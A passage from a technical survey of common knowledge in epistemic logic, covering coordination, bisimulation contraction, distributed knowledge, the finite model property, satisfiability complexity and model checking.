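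Sending everything makes the agents' states grow exponentially, so van der Meyden also studies protocols that exchange less. If agents do not tell each other about their decisions, then under some further assumptions, a protocol that implements the program decides at least as early in every run as any other protocol with the same exchange of information. This can fail if agents announce that they have decided, because an agent that discovers its own fault may then help the others decide sooner by continuing to act as though it were nonfaulty.

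Verifying that a protocol decides as early as possible requires comparing when it decides with when common knowledge arises. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) includes a model of Dwork and Moses's protocol.

### Weaker forms of coordination

Many systems do not need exact simultaneity. Halpern and Moses define three weaker notions of common knowledge. Each is the greatest fixed point of X = E′(φ ∧ X), where E′ is a weaker version of "everyone knows".

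| Notion | Meaning of E′ φ | Coordination it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | within some interval of length ε around now, each member knows φ at some time | all act within ε of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge | each member knows φ at some time in the run | if one acts, all act at some time |
| Timestamped common knowledge | each member knows φ when its own clock reads T | all act at time T on their own clocks |

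R2 and D2 attain ε-common knowledge of the message as soon as R2 sends it. A broadcast that will certainly reach everyone but may take arbitrarily long creates eventual common knowledge, but not ε-common knowledge. The generals cannot attain even eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that neither general ever attacks under a protocol which guarantees that if one attacks, the other will attack at some time.

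Failed communication, however, can create these weaker kinds of knowledge. In another of their examples, R2 and D2 have synchronised clocks and send each other "OK" at every tick, as long as all previous messages arrived on time. If a message does not arrive on time, its intended recipient stops sending, and the other processor notices one tick later. It is then ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one tick, that something went wrong.

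If the clocks always agree, timestamped common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge at time T. If they differ by at most ε, it implies ε-common knowledge, and if every clock reads T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge. It suits protocols that run in phases, where "the end of phase 2" can serve as the clock reading even if the processors reach it at different times. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) describes a later generalisation by Ben-Zvi and Moses for agents that must act at exact time differences from each other.

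The ε and eventual versions of common knowledge need care in a specification because they do not imply that φ is true now. Everyone may know φ at one moment in an interval and know ¬φ at another.

### Does it depend on the model?

Real processors do not start a round at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses prove that if one processor might always be slightly behind another, the processors cannot gain any common knowledge beyond what they had at the start. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) draws the same conclusion about people when time is measured finely enough, say in milliseconds. Yet people and computers seem to coordinate all the time.

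Fischer and Immerman objected that such conclusions depend on how one models the system. They describe a protocol in which processors exchange messages through buffers, and model it in two ways. In the fine-grained model, each step is the sending or receiving of a single message. A step changes the state of at most two components, so in any group of three or more processors, at least one processor's state stays the same and no new common knowledge can arise. In the coarse model, each step is a whole round of sending and receiving, so all the processors are always in the same round, and the number of the current round is common knowledge.

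The two models describe the same message exchanges and differ only in when one asks what the processors know. Fischer and Immerman concluded that knowledge must be defined relative to a chosen set of global states, but left open the question of when a best choice exists.

Fagin and colleagues accept coarser modelling as one way out of the paradox, alongside weaker coordination. According to Halpern and Moses, coarser modelling is safe if every history that a processor can have in the full system also occurs in some run where the processors change phase simultaneously. No processor will then ever observe anything that contradicts the assumption of simultaneity.

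This test concerns only what the processors can observe, and the brief differences in timing may still matter. The sites of a distributed database usually record a transaction at slightly different times, and their records are inconsistent until all have finished. A model that treats the update as a single step leaves out that interval, so it cannot be used to check what happens then.

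## Can a model be shrunk without changing what is common knowledge?

Some worlds in a model may be redundant. A system can have internal details that no requirement mentions, and each combination of these details produces another copy of the same situation. Merging the copies makes the model smaller, but it must not change whether any formula is true. If the merged worlds are related by a bisimulation, every formula built from K_i and C_G keeps its truth value.

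### Matching worlds step by step

A bisimulation is a relation between the worlds of two models, which may be the same model. Whenever it relates w to w′, three conditions must hold:

- The same atomic facts are true at w and w′.
- If w ∼_i v for some agent i, then there is a world v′ such that w′ ∼_i v′ and the bisimulation relates v to v′.
- If w′ ∼_i v′ for some agent i, then there is a world v such that w ∼_i v and the bisimulation relates v to v′.

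Two worlds are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

Suppose the counter in the five-world row runs from 0 to 5 instead. Agent 1 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3 or, now, 4 from 5. Agent 2 cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. The only atomic fact, p, is "the counter is at neither end", which is false at 0 and 5. The row is now symmetric, and the relation between each number n and 5 − n is a bisimulation. At 1, agent 1 cannot rule out 0 and agent 2 cannot rule out 2, just as at 4, agent 1 cannot rule out 5 and agent 2 cannot rule out 3.

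Bisimilar worlds agree on every formula built from atomic facts with "not", "and", K_i and C_G. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues state this theorem and leave the proof to the reader. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula, and the step for common knowledge copies a chain of links. Suppose a bisimulation relates w to w′, and related worlds are already known to agree on φ. If C_G φ is false at w, then a chain w, w_1, w_2, …, w_k of links for members of G leads from w to a world where φ is false.

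1. By the second condition, the agent whose link leads from w to w_1 also has a link from w′ to some world w′_1, and the bisimulation relates w_1 to w′_1.
2. The same condition applies to w_1 and w′_1, which gives a world w′_2 related to w_2, and so on along the chain.
3. After k steps, the copied chain reaches a world w′_k related to w_k. Since related worlds agree on φ, it is false at w′_k, and so C_G φ is false at w′.

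The third condition gives the same result with w and w′ exchanged. A chain of one link takes care of K_i φ.

The proof works for chains of any length, so it covers all of the infinitely many levels of common knowledge. It also doesn't assume that each world has a link to itself, so it applies to common belief too, for which Ågotnes states the same result.

### Merging bisimilar worlds

Merging bisimilar worlds can shrink a model without changing what is common knowledge. The resulting model, called the bisimulation contraction, has one world for each class of bisimilar worlds. One class is linked to another for agent i if some world in the first is linked to some world in the second for i. The relation that pairs each world with its class is a bisimulation, so merging doesn't change the truth of any formula with K_i or C_G. After worlds unreachable from the actual world are also removed,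 no smaller model is bisimilar to the original.

Partition refinement finds the classes by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them. At first it puts two worlds in the same group if the same atomic facts are true at both. In each round it separates two worlds in the same group if some agent's links lead from them to different sets of groups. The procedure stops after a round that splits nothing.

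For the counter from 0 to 5, the first groups are {0, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. At 1 and 4, agent 1 has a link to a world in the group {0, 5}, but at 2 and 3 no agent does. The first round therefore splits the larger group into {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The second round changes nothing, so the contraction has three worlds instead of six. In the original row from 0 to 4, where p is false only at 4, the rounds separate world 3, then 2, then 1 from the rest, so no two worlds merge.

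Each round except the last increases the number of groups, so there are never more rounds than worlds. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that deciding whether two finite models are bisimilar is in P. Which worlds merge depends on which atomic facts the model records. If the specification also covered whether the counter is even, 2 and 3 would start in different groups and could not merge.

Epistemic planning looks for sequences of actions that give agents the knowledge they need. Every action produces a new model, and according to *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024), planners typically contract each one to keep it small. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann's version of partition refinement gives bisimilar models identical contractions, so a planner can recognise a situation it has met before without a separate test. A public announcement is an action that removes the worlds where the announced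 formula is false. A planner may contract before or after it, because bisimilar models remain bisimilar after the same announcement, as van Benthem proves in *One is a Lonely Number* (2006).

### Why distributed knowledge is different

Merging bisimilar worlds can destroy distributed knowledge, which is what someone with all the agents' information would know. Suppose two coins lie on a table, and agent 1 sees only the first and agent 2 only the second. The only atomic fact is p, "the coins match". The four worlds are HH, HT, TH and TT, and neither agent knows in any of them whether p is true. But p is distributed knowledge at HH, because together the agents can rule out the other three worlds.

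HH is bisimilar to TT, and HT to TH. The contraction therefore has only two worlds, one where the coins match and one where they do not, and neither agent can tell the two worlds apart. In this model, p is not distributed knowledge. *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (Roelofsen, 2005) uses these two models, without the coins, to show that bisimulation does not preserve the operator D_G.

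The proof for C_G does not work for D_G, because D_G depends on the worlds that all the members have a link to. In the two-world model, both agents have a link from the matching world to the other world. At HH, each agent has a corresponding link, as the definition requires, but agent 1's leads to HT and agent 2's leads to TH.

Roelofsen's remedy is collective bisimulation, which also requires counterparts for the links that all members of a group share. It preserves D_G, and *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (2026) bases its proofs on a variant. But merging collectively bisimilar worlds can still change distributed knowledge. Swapping heads and tails on both coins turns HH into TT and HT into TH, so each pair is collectively bisimilar, and merging the pairs still gives the two-world model. Merging preserves distributed knowledge if no agent can tell the merged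 worlds apart, but here each agent can tell HH from TT.

One can also question the definition of distributed knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that the agents know the same formulas in both models, so it is unclear what they could tell each other in one model but not the other. In the coin example they could say which side is up, but the language has no formula for that. Roelofsen discusses an alternative definition under which φ is distributed knowledge only if it follows from formulas that members of the group know. Under this definition, bisimulation preserves distributed knowledge, and p is not distributed knowledge in either model.

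### Matching only a limited number of steps

If the formulas in a specification have limited knowledge depth (the greatest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another), a weaker kind of matching is enough. Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if the same atomic facts are true at both. They are (n + 1)-bisimilar if, in addition, every link from either world can be matched with a link from the other, for the same agent, that leads to an n-bisimilar world. After n rounds, partition refinement has grouped the worlds into classes of n-bisimilar worlds.

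Two n-bisimilar worlds agree on every formula of knowledge depth at most n that does not contain C_G. Each nested K_i uses up one step, and after n steps only atomic facts remain to be compared. Bolander and Burigana (2024) recall in *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions (Preprint)* that the converse also holds on finite models.

This weaker matching does not preserve C_G. In the row of worlds from 0 to 4, p is true everywhere except at 4. Three steps from 0 lead no further than 3, so world 0 is 3-bisimilar to the world of a one-world model in which p is true. Yet C p is true in the one-world model and false in the row. A longer row gives the same result for any larger number of steps, although C p contains only one operator.

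Bolander and Burigana studied agents who can reason about each other's knowledge only to some depth k. They found that merging k-bisimilar worlds often leaves a model much larger than necessary. Their models need not have indistinguishability relations, so links can be one-way. In a chain of k one-way links between worlds where p is true, no two worlds are k-bisimilar, because each is at a different distance from the end, so none merge. But evaluated from its first world, the whole chain is k-bisimilar to a single world where p is true, with a link to itself.

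A world d steps from the actual one has to match only to depth k − d. Bolander and Burigana therefore let a world nearer the actual one replace one further away, redirecting links to it instead of merging the two. Their contraction is as small as possible and can be exponentially smaller than the standard one. But it can change what is common knowledge. With k = 3, it would reduce the five-world row, with 0 as the actual world, to a single world and make C p true.

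### Two infinite chains

Shilov and Garanina use two infinite models to show that no formula built from K_1 and K_2 is equivalent to C p. An equivalent formula would have to have the same truth value as C p in every model. Both of their models have worlds 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Agent 2 cannot tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3, agent 1 cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and the links continue to alternate in this way. The models differ only in that p is true everywhere in the first and false only at 0 in the second.

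C p is true at every world of the first model. It is false at every world of the second, because a finite chain of links leads from each world to 0, where p is false. Let φ be any formula built from atomic facts with K_1, K_2, "not" and "and", and let n be its knowledge depth. From world n + 1 in either model, n steps lead no lower than world 1, so p is true at every world within reach. The two starting worlds are therefore n-bisimilar and agree on φ. Since they disagree on C p, φ is not equivalent to C p.

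The same argument works on finite models if both rows end at world n + 1. Allowing distributed knowledge in φ does not help, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues note for similar chains. The agents never share a link between two different worlds, so a fact is distributed knowledge between them exactly when it is true.

This result is compatible with van Benthem's lemma that two worlds in finite models are bisimilar if they satisfy the same formulas with K_i. Bisimilar worlds agree on C p, so whenever two worlds in finite models disagree on C p, some formula without C_G also separates them. That formula varies with the pair of worlds, and its knowledge depth grows with the distance to the nearest world where p is false, whereas the single formula C p separates all such pairs.

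Under contraction, the first chain shrinks to a single world because all its worlds are bisimilar, while the second does not shrink because its worlds are at different distances from 0. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use another infinite model with a finite bisimilar counterpart to prove that no formula can express that a model is finite, even with operators for common and distributed knowledge.

### One formula for a whole model

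If p is the only atomic fact, C p describes the one-world model completely. Any world where C p is true, in a model of any size, is bisimilar to that single world. Van Benthem proves that every world s in a finite model has such a description, often called its characteristic formula, which is true at exactly those worlds, in any model, that are bisimilar to s.

1. Contract the model. Any two remaining worlds disagree on some formula, so each world u has a formula δ_u, a conjunction of finitely many such formulas, that is true at u and at no other remaining world. Include in δ_u the atomic facts that are true and false at u.
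2. Describe the links. If agent i has links from u to certain worlds, then wherever δ_u is true, agent i must consider the formula δ_v possible for each of these worlds v, and must know that one of them is true.
3. State that δ_s is true and that it is common knowledge that exactly one of the formulas δ_u is true and that the description of the links is correct.

Suppose the finished formula is true at a world t of another model. Every world reachable from t satisfies exactly one δ_u, so we can relate it to that u. This relation is a bisimulation because related worlds have the same atomic facts, and the two halves of step 2 supply the counterparts that the other two conditions require.

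Van Benthem's example is a stranger in ancient Rome who asks a local whether this is the road to the Colosseum. Let p be "this is the road", and call the stranger agent 1 and the local agent 2. The model has two worlds, one where p is true and one where it is false. The stranger cannot tell them apart and the local can. Here the formulas δ_u are simply p and ¬p. At both worlds the stranger must consider both p and ¬p possible, which gives ¬K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 ¬p. The local must know p where it is true and ¬p where it is false, which gives K_2 p ∨ K_2 ¬p. If this is in fact the road, the characteristic formula is

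p ∧ C(¬K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 ¬p ∧ (K_2 p ∨ K_2 ¬p)).

Without the operator C, the formula would also be true in a model where the stranger is unsure whether the local knows the way.

A formula without common knowledge can describe a world only to a fixed depth. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) uses a standard series of such descriptions. The description of depth 0 lists the atomic facts. The description of depth k also states, for each agent, which descriptions of depth k − 1 the agent considers possible and that the agent knows one of them is true. It is true at exactly the worlds that are k-bisimilar to the one described. No description in this series singles out the one-world model, since the two infinite chains show that only a formula with C_G can do so.

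### Matching systems that run over time

Two states can be bisimilar with respect to knowledge but have different futures. Suppose a lamp is off in states a and b, and no agent can tell them apart. The lamp comes on at the next tick after a but never comes on after b. A reduction that considers only the knowledge links may merge a and b, even though the formula X "the lamp is on" is true at a and false at b.

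A bisimulation between environments must therefore match more than facts and observations. Engelhardt and colleagues define it as a map from the states of one environment to those of another, with three further requirements:

- The map must send the initial states of the first environment exactly onto those of the second.
- Every transition from a state must have a counterpart from the state's image, and the other way round.
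- If there is a fairness condition, the states that fair runs must keep visiting must correspond.

A run can then be copied one transition at a time, just like a chain of links, so the temporal operators cause no new difficulty. It is less clear whether such a reduction saves time in practice. Engelhardt and colleagues cite experiments by Fisler and Vardi which suggest that it is of limited use for purely temporal model checking, and arguments by van der Meyden and Zhang that it might be worthwhile in the much larger search spaces that arise when checking how information flows through a system.

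This kind of matching also explains why a program that uses the observational view can treat states, not traces, as the worlds. Two traces that end in the same state have the same possible futures, and the agents make the same observations at the end of both. Shilov and Garanina prove that replacing each trace with its last state preserves every formula in a language with operators for knowledge, common knowledge and actions. Van Benthem and Pacuit, in *The Tree of Knowledge in Action*, use the same relation in the opposite direction to unfold a model into a collection of trees. Replacing traces with states may not preserve formulas about the past, since two traces can reach the same state by different routes.

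In Shilov and Garanina's setting a trace may begin in any state. If only some states are initial, others may be unreachable. These must not count as possibilities, because an agent that knows how the system works can rule them out even if they would look the same to it as the actual state. Suppose a and b are reachable states and u is not. Agent 1 makes the same observation in a as in u, and agent 2 makes the same observation in u as in b, but both agents can tell every other pair of these states apart. If p is true at a and u but false at b, then C p is true at a. A program that did not exclude u would find a chain from a through u to b and report that C p is false at a. An unreachable state can therefore cause an error about C p even if p is true in that state.

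Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that any state which shares an agent's observation with a reachable state is also reachable. Deleting the unreachable states always achieves this and does not change the truth of any formula. For very large systems, they prefer to use constructions that already meet the requirement, so that nothing has to be deleted.

With synchronous perfect recall, the last state of a trace does not determine what the agents know. In the message system, the traces w d, w d d, w d d d and so on all end with the message delivered, but each further tick adds a level of "the receiver knows that the sender knows".

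So no two of these traces are bisimilar, and every model bisimilar to the full set of traces has infinitely many worlds. For knowledge formulas of a fixed depth without C_G, matching for a limited number of steps still leaves finitely many cases, which a program can record as finite structures called k-trees.

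## Does every satisfiable formula have a finite model?

Every satisfiable formula of epistemic logic with common knowledge and no temporal operators has a finite model, which means the logic has the finite model property. If the length of a formula also limits the size of the model it needs, satisfiability is decidable, because a program can try every model up to that size. Common knowledge makes the finite model property harder to prove, since C_G stands for infinitely many levels of knowledge and the standard completeness proof for modal logics fails on it.

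### Why the standard proof fails

A logic is compact if a set of formulas is satisfiable whenever each of its finite subsets is. Epistemic logic with only the operators K_i is compact. With C_G it is not, as this infinite set shows:

¬C p, E p, E² p, E³ p, …

Any finite subset contains formulas E^k p only up to some k. All its formulas are true at the first world of a long enough row like those described earlier, where p is false only at the last world. But no world satisfies the whole set, because C p is true whenever every E^k p is true.

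This limits what a proof system can do. A proof has finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many formulas from the set. Since those formulas have a model, a sound system cannot derive a contradiction from them. The set is therefore consistent, which means that no contradiction follows from it by proof, and yet it has no model. At best, a proof system can guarantee that each single consistent formula has a model, or equivalently that every valid formula has a proof. (A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model.)

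The standard proof of that guarantee builds a very large model called the canonical model. Its worlds are maximal consistent sets, which are consistent sets that contain either φ or ¬φ for every formula φ of the language. Two worlds are linked for agent i if they contain the same formulas of the form K_i φ. The proof then shows that a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to that world.

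This last step fails for C_G. Every consistent set extends to a maximal one, so some world Γ contains the infinite set above. Since Γ contains E^k p for every k, every world reachable from Γ by a chain of links contains p. So C p is true at Γ, even though Γ contains ¬C p.

### A model made from finitely many formulas

The repair is to build a separate, finite model for each consistent formula φ, using only the formulas that matter for φ.

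1. Collect φ and all its subformulas. For each C_G ψ among them, add K_i C_G ψ for every member i of G. Then add the negation of everything collected so far. The result is the closure of φ.
2. Take as worlds the maximal consistent subsets of the closure.
3. Give agent i a link between two worlds if they contain the same formulas of the form K_i ψ.
4. Prove that a formula in the closure is true at a world exactly when it is a member of that world.

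Zenger (2026), in *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*, uses essentially this closure and notes that it is always finite. Adding K_i C_G ψ does not lead to endless further additions, because C_G ψ and its subformulas are already in the closure.

In step 4, the standard argument is enough for the operators K_i. For C_G, one direction follows from the fixed-point axiom. If a world w contains C_G ψ, it also contains K_i C_G ψ for each member i of G. Any world linked to w for agent i then contains K_i C_G ψ too, and therefore C_G ψ and ψ, since whatever an agent knows is true. Repeating this argument at each link shows that every world along any chain of such links from w contains ψ.

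The other direction uses the induction rule. Suppose every world reachable from w contains ψ. There are finitely many such worlds, each a finite set of formulas, so a single formula ρ can express that the actual world is one of them. This formula joins the members of each reachable world with "and", then joins the resulting descriptions with "or".

The implication ρ → ψ is provable because ψ is part of every description in ρ. The implication ρ → K_i ρ is also provable for each member i. No link for agent i connects a reachable world to an unreachable one, so the two worlds disagree about some formula K_i θ. Agents know what they know and what they don't know, so at the reachable world agent i can rule out the unreachable one. The two implications give ρ → E_G(ρ ∧ ψ), and the induction rule then gives ρ → C_G ψ. Since w is one of the worlds that ρ describes, w contains C_G ψ. This argument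 doesn't work in the canonical model, because ρ could be infinitely long.

When the construction is applied to C p with two agents, the closure contains C p, p, K_1 C p, K_2 C p and their negations. Only three of the sixteen ways to choose which of the four unnegated formulas are true are consistent, because C p, K_1 C p and K_2 C p are equivalent and each implies p. The model therefore has one world that contains C p, one that contains p without C p, and one that contains ¬p. Both agents can tell the first world from the other two, but neither can tell those two apart. So C p is true only at the first world, which is the only one that contains it.

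### How large the model can be

If φ has f symbols and there are n agents, its closure has at most (n + 1)f formulas, not counting negations. For each of these formulas, a world contains either the formula or its negation, so there are at most 2^((n + 1)f) worlds.

Trying every model of this size would take more than exponential time. A faster method starts with all the subsets of the closure that pass some simple tests, for instance that a set containing K_i ψ also contains ψ. It treats these sets as worlds, links them as in step 3, and repeatedly deletes any world that lacks a required link or chain of links. A world that contains ¬K_i ψ must have a link for agent i to a world that contains ¬ψ, and a world that contains ¬C_G ψ must have a chain of links to one. Every round deletes at least one of the exponentially many worlds, so the procedure takes exponential time. The formula φ is satisfiable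 exactly when some remaining world contains it.

The bound above depends on the number of agents, so it is useless if there are infinitely many. Halpern and Shore (2018), in *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents*, argue that infinite sets are often the easiest way to model groups with no fixed limit on their size, such as the nodes of the Internet. If G is infinite, E_G φ is no longer a finite conjunction of the formulas K_i φ. Halpern and Shore still give complete axiom systems for knowledge and for belief, and a decision procedure that takes time exponential in the length of the formula, even if each operator C_G counts as only three symbols however large G is.

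Halpern and Shore's procedure needs access to certain facts about how the groups overlap. For example, E_G p ∧ ¬E_H p is satisfiable exactly when H has a member outside G, so any procedure must determine whether such a member exists. If agents know what they do not know, the procedure may also need to determine how many such members there are. Halpern and Shore point out that this matters for finite groups too. In some security systems, a name stands for a set of agents. To decide validity there, an algorithm must find not only the agents behind one name but also those that belong to one name and not another.

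### A short formula that needs 2^m worlds

Without C_G, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents. A formula of knowledge depth d concerns only worlds within d links of the actual one. A program can therefore search for a tree-shaped model one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each branch. With C_G, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, a result that Diéguez and Férnandez-Duque credit to a 1992 paper by Halpern and Moses. (With a single agent, C_G means the same as K_1, so adding it changes nothing.)

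The search by short branches fails because a short formula with C_G can require an exponentially long chain of worlds. The counter from the earlier examples shows how. Let it run from 0 to 2^m − 1, and write the number in binary with m atomic facts b_0, …, b_(m−1), where b_0 is the lowest bit. As before, agent 1 sees half the number rounded down, and agent 2 sees half the number rounded up. The formula states that every bit is 0 and that two things are common knowledge:

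- Agent 1 knows the value of every bit except b_0, whose value it does not know.
- If the number ends in a 0 followed by one or more 1s, agent 2 considers it possible that this 0 is a 1, that the 1s after it are 0s, and that all the higher bits are the same.

The first condition is the conjunction of (K_1 b_j ∨ K_1 ¬b_j) for every j ≥ 1, together with ¬K_1 b_0 ∧ ¬K_1 ¬b_0. The second needs a clause for each position of the last 0 and each higher bit.

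Both conditions describe adding 1 to the number. With three bits, the actual world is 000. Agent 1 does not know the lowest bit, so there must be a world 001. There, the second condition requires agent 2 to consider 010 possible. Agent 1 does not know the lowest bit at 010 either, so there must be a world 011, where agent 2 must consider 100 possible. Because the conditions are common knowledge, they apply at every world reached this way, and the steps continue up to 111.

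Every model of the formula therefore has a world for each of the 2^m numbers. Different atomic facts are true at these worlds, so no two are bisimilar and they cannot be merged to make the model smaller. The length of the formula grows only polynomially in m, but with 30 bits every model has more than a billion worlds. The exponential bound on model size therefore cannot be replaced by a polynomial one.

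Satisfiability is EXPTIME-hard because formulas can describe long chains that also branch. Length alone is not enough, since a program can follow a single chain of any length by remembering the current world and counting the steps. LTL formulas can also describe binary counters, yet LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. Branching lets a formula of modest length state that a player has a winning strategy in a two-player game whose positions are strings of m bits. The formula requires a world for some good move at that player's turn and a world for every possible move at the opponent's turn. Such a game may last for exponentially many moves, and deciding who can win is EXPTIME-complete in general.

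### Satisfiability with time

In the 1980s, Halpern and Vardi classified 96 logics of knowledge and time. The logics differ in features such as whether agents remember the past, whether time branches, and whether the language includes common knowledge. Shilov and Garanina summarise the results for CTL from Halpern and Vardi's 1986 paper in a table with these entries:

| Language | Synchronous perfect recall | Observational view |
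|---|---|---|
| CTL with K_i and C_G, two or more agents | Π¹₁ | EXPTIME |
| CTL with K_i, two or more agents | non-elementary | EXPTIME |
| CTL with K_1, one agent | doubly exponential time | EXPTIME |

Under the observational view, adding common knowledge to CTL with knowledge does not move the problem to a harder complexity class. CTL already has an operator, AG, that reaches arbitrarily far along paths, much as C_G does along chains of links. Fischer and Immerman (1986), in *Interpreting Logics of Knowledge in Propositional Dynamic Logic with Converse*, also found that adding any combination of knowledge and common knowledge operators to an EXPTIME-complete logic can leave it EXPTIME-complete. They translated knowledge into a logic of programs that can run backwards as well as forwards.

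Shilov and Garanina use a similar translation for their own upper bound. They replace each agent with an arbitrary action, and "agent i knows φ" with "φ is true after any number of repetitions of i's action, each done either forwards or backwards". The relation between situations connected in this way is always an equivalence relation, as indistinguishability must be.

Perfect recall makes satisfiability much harder, and adding common knowledge makes it harder than ordinary undecidable problems. For a problem such as whether a program halts, an algorithm can at least list all the cases where the answer is yes. If validity is complete for Π¹₁, no algorithm can list the valid formulas, so no axiom system whose proofs a program can check is complete. No algorithm can list the satisfiable formulas either, so they cannot all have finite models that a program can check. If they did, a program could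 list them by trying one finite model after another.

The difficulty comes from a grid formed by time in one direction and the agents' links between runs in the other. Under synchronous perfect recall, an agent that cannot tell two runs apart at one tick could not tell them apart at any earlier tick, so a link at one tick is also present at every earlier tick. With C_G, a formula can express a condition on a whole row, however long, and can use the rows to describe the steps of an unlimited computation.

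#### Two answers for CTL without common knowledge

The table's entry for CTL with K_i and two or more agents implies that satisfiability is decidable, though with extremely high complexity. Cătălin Dima's *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) proves that it is undecidable. Both results concern synchronous perfect recall without common knowledge, but they use different definitions of what an agent observes.

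Halpern and Vardi give each agent a local state, which need not be connected to the atomic facts in the formula. *Positive and negative results on the decidability of the model-checking problem* (Dima, 2011) sets out a semantics in which each agent observes the truth values of a fixed set of atomic facts.

Under the first definition, two runs can agree on every fact the formula mentions and still look different to an agent, because its local state may contain other details. Someone constructing a model can use these details to remove unwanted links. Under Dima's definition, two runs must be indistinguishable to an agent if they have agreed at every tick on the facts the agent observes.

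This can make K_i very powerful. Suppose agent 1 observes no facts. It can then tell only the time, so K_1 φ means that φ is true at the end of every trace of the current length, which implies that φ is common knowledge in every group. A language without C_G therefore contains an operator at least as strong as C_G, which is probably why satisfiability becomes undecidable.

The 2008 paper also adapts the standard model-checking algorithm for CTL to handle knowledge operators. A language can therefore have a model-checking algorithm even if its satisfiability problem is undecidable.

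### Intuitionistic common knowledge

In intuitionistic logic, a statement is true only once there is a proof or other information that establishes it, so p ∨ ¬p can fail. Zenger studies common knowledge in this setting. A model has links for the agents and an order between worlds, where w ≤ v means that v has at least the information in w. In one interpretation, the worlds are stages in the history of mathematics, each with the theorems proved so far, and the agents are mathematicians who know only some of those theorems.

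If w ≤ v and agent i considers u possible at v, then agent i must also consider u possible at w. Without this condition, an agent could lose knowledge when someone proves a theorem the agent has never heard of. The reachability definition of common knowledge stays the same.

Zenger considers four versions of the logic, from one with no further conditions on the links to one where they are equivalence relations. All four have the finite model property, and deciding validity takes at most exponential time in each. With equivalence relations the problem is EXPTIME-complete, because ordinary epistemic logic with common knowledge translates into it efficiently. Unlike the classical proof system above, Zenger's systems have no induction rule. Instead, a branch of a proof may return to an earlier step, under conditions that exclude circular reasoning. A program can search for such proofs by solving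 a certain kind of infinite game.

In the version with equivalence relations, no agent's knowledge grows as information does, because if w ≤ v, each agent's links from w and v lead to exactly the same worlds. An agent either knows p from the start or never will, so K_i p ∨ ¬K_i p is valid even though p ∨ ¬p is not. Zenger calls these agents hyper-skeptical because they distrust every theorem that anyone proves later. Equivalence relations are the usual choice for knowledge in verification, but they may be a poor choice for agents who are supposed to learn from growing information.

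### Topological models

For topological models, where open sets represent the evidence that agents might obtain, the answer depends on how one defines knowledge. Diéguez and Fernández-Duque use a language that can express common knowledge and patterns such as "agent 1's links, then agent 2's, repeated any number of times". They prove that under the usual definition of K_i, this logic has the finite model property with a computable bound on model size, so it is decidable.

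Under the alternative definition, K_i φ requires φ to be true only at the other worlds in the agent's open set, not at the actual world. The finite model property then fails with two agents. The counterexample resembles the rows of worlds used above, but has no end in either direction. The worlds are the multiples of ½. Agent 1 groups each whole number n with n + ½, and agent 2 groups it with n − ½. Because the actual world is excluded, each agent's link from a world leads only to the other world in its group. From 0, agent 1's link leads to ½, and agent 2's link then leads to 1. From any whole number, following the links in this order leads to the next whole number, and following them in the opposite order leads to the previous one.

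The counterexample formula requires common knowledge that every world has exactly one partner for each agent. It also requires q to be true somewhere to the right of the current world, but not at that world or anywhere to its left. Making q true only at 1 satisfies the formula. In a finite model, however, repeated steps to the right eventually return to the starting world, so every world to the right is also to the left and the formula cannot hold. Under the usual definition, a chain could stay at a world for one step and so reverse direction, and the formula could not separate right from left.

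Diéguez and Fernández-Duque note that the finite model property also fails in ordinary Kripke models with indistinguishability relations if the language includes a version of each K_i that ignores the actual world. Even a small extension of the language of common knowledge can therefore make the property fail.

A logic can be decidable without having the finite model property, as is the case for the temporal logic on which they base the counterexample. They conjecture that their own logic is also decidable under the alternative definition, and have proved this for a class of spaces called T_D. In this class, some satisfiable formulas have only infinite topological models, even with a single agent. The proof therefore works by searching for a finite Kripke model, which can then be unfolded into an infinite topological one.

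## How hard is the check on a finite model?

Checking common knowledge on a finite model listed in full takes little more work than checking what a single agent knows. The check becomes harder when a short description stands for a very large model, as it does for most real programs. Even then, adding C_G to the language does not move model checking into a higher complexity class, although it does move satisfiability into one.

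### Searching a listed model

By the time the labelling algorithm from the first section reaches C_G φ, it has already marked φ true or false at every world. It then takes three steps:

1. Collect all the worlds where φ is false.
2. Follow the links of the members of G from these worlds, and from every new world this leads to, until no new worlds turn up.
3. Mark C_G φ false at all the worlds found and true at all the others.

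Links for knowledge run both ways, so those of G divide the model into connected components. If φ is true at every world in a component, C_G φ is true at all of them, and otherwise it is false at all of them. Links for common belief may be one-way, so the search starts at the worlds where φ is false and follows links backwards. Common belief in φ fails at each world the search reaches, which includes a starting world only if the search arrives there again.

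The search handles each world and each link a fixed number of times, and the other operators take no longer. The total time is therefore proportional to the size of the model (its worlds plus its links) multiplied by the length of the formula. Shilov and Garanina prove this bound for CTL with knowledge, common knowledge and actions by replacing C_G φ with its greatest-fixed-point definition and then applying a known algorithm for fixed points.

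Listing every link can be wasteful, because linking each pair of 1,000 worlds that an agent cannot tell apart takes 499,500 links. A program can instead add one node for each of the agent's cells and connect it to every world in that cell, which takes only 1,000 links in this example. The search then alternates between worlds and cells and finds the same components.

In the row of worlds from 0 to 4, where p is false only at 4, the search starts at 4 and follows the links down to 0, so C p is false everywhere. Fixed-point iteration reaches the same answer by starting with all five worlds and, in each round, keeping only those where everyone knows that p is true and that the actual world is still in the set. The set is empty after four rounds, as in the earlier table, and a fifth round confirms that it no longer changes.

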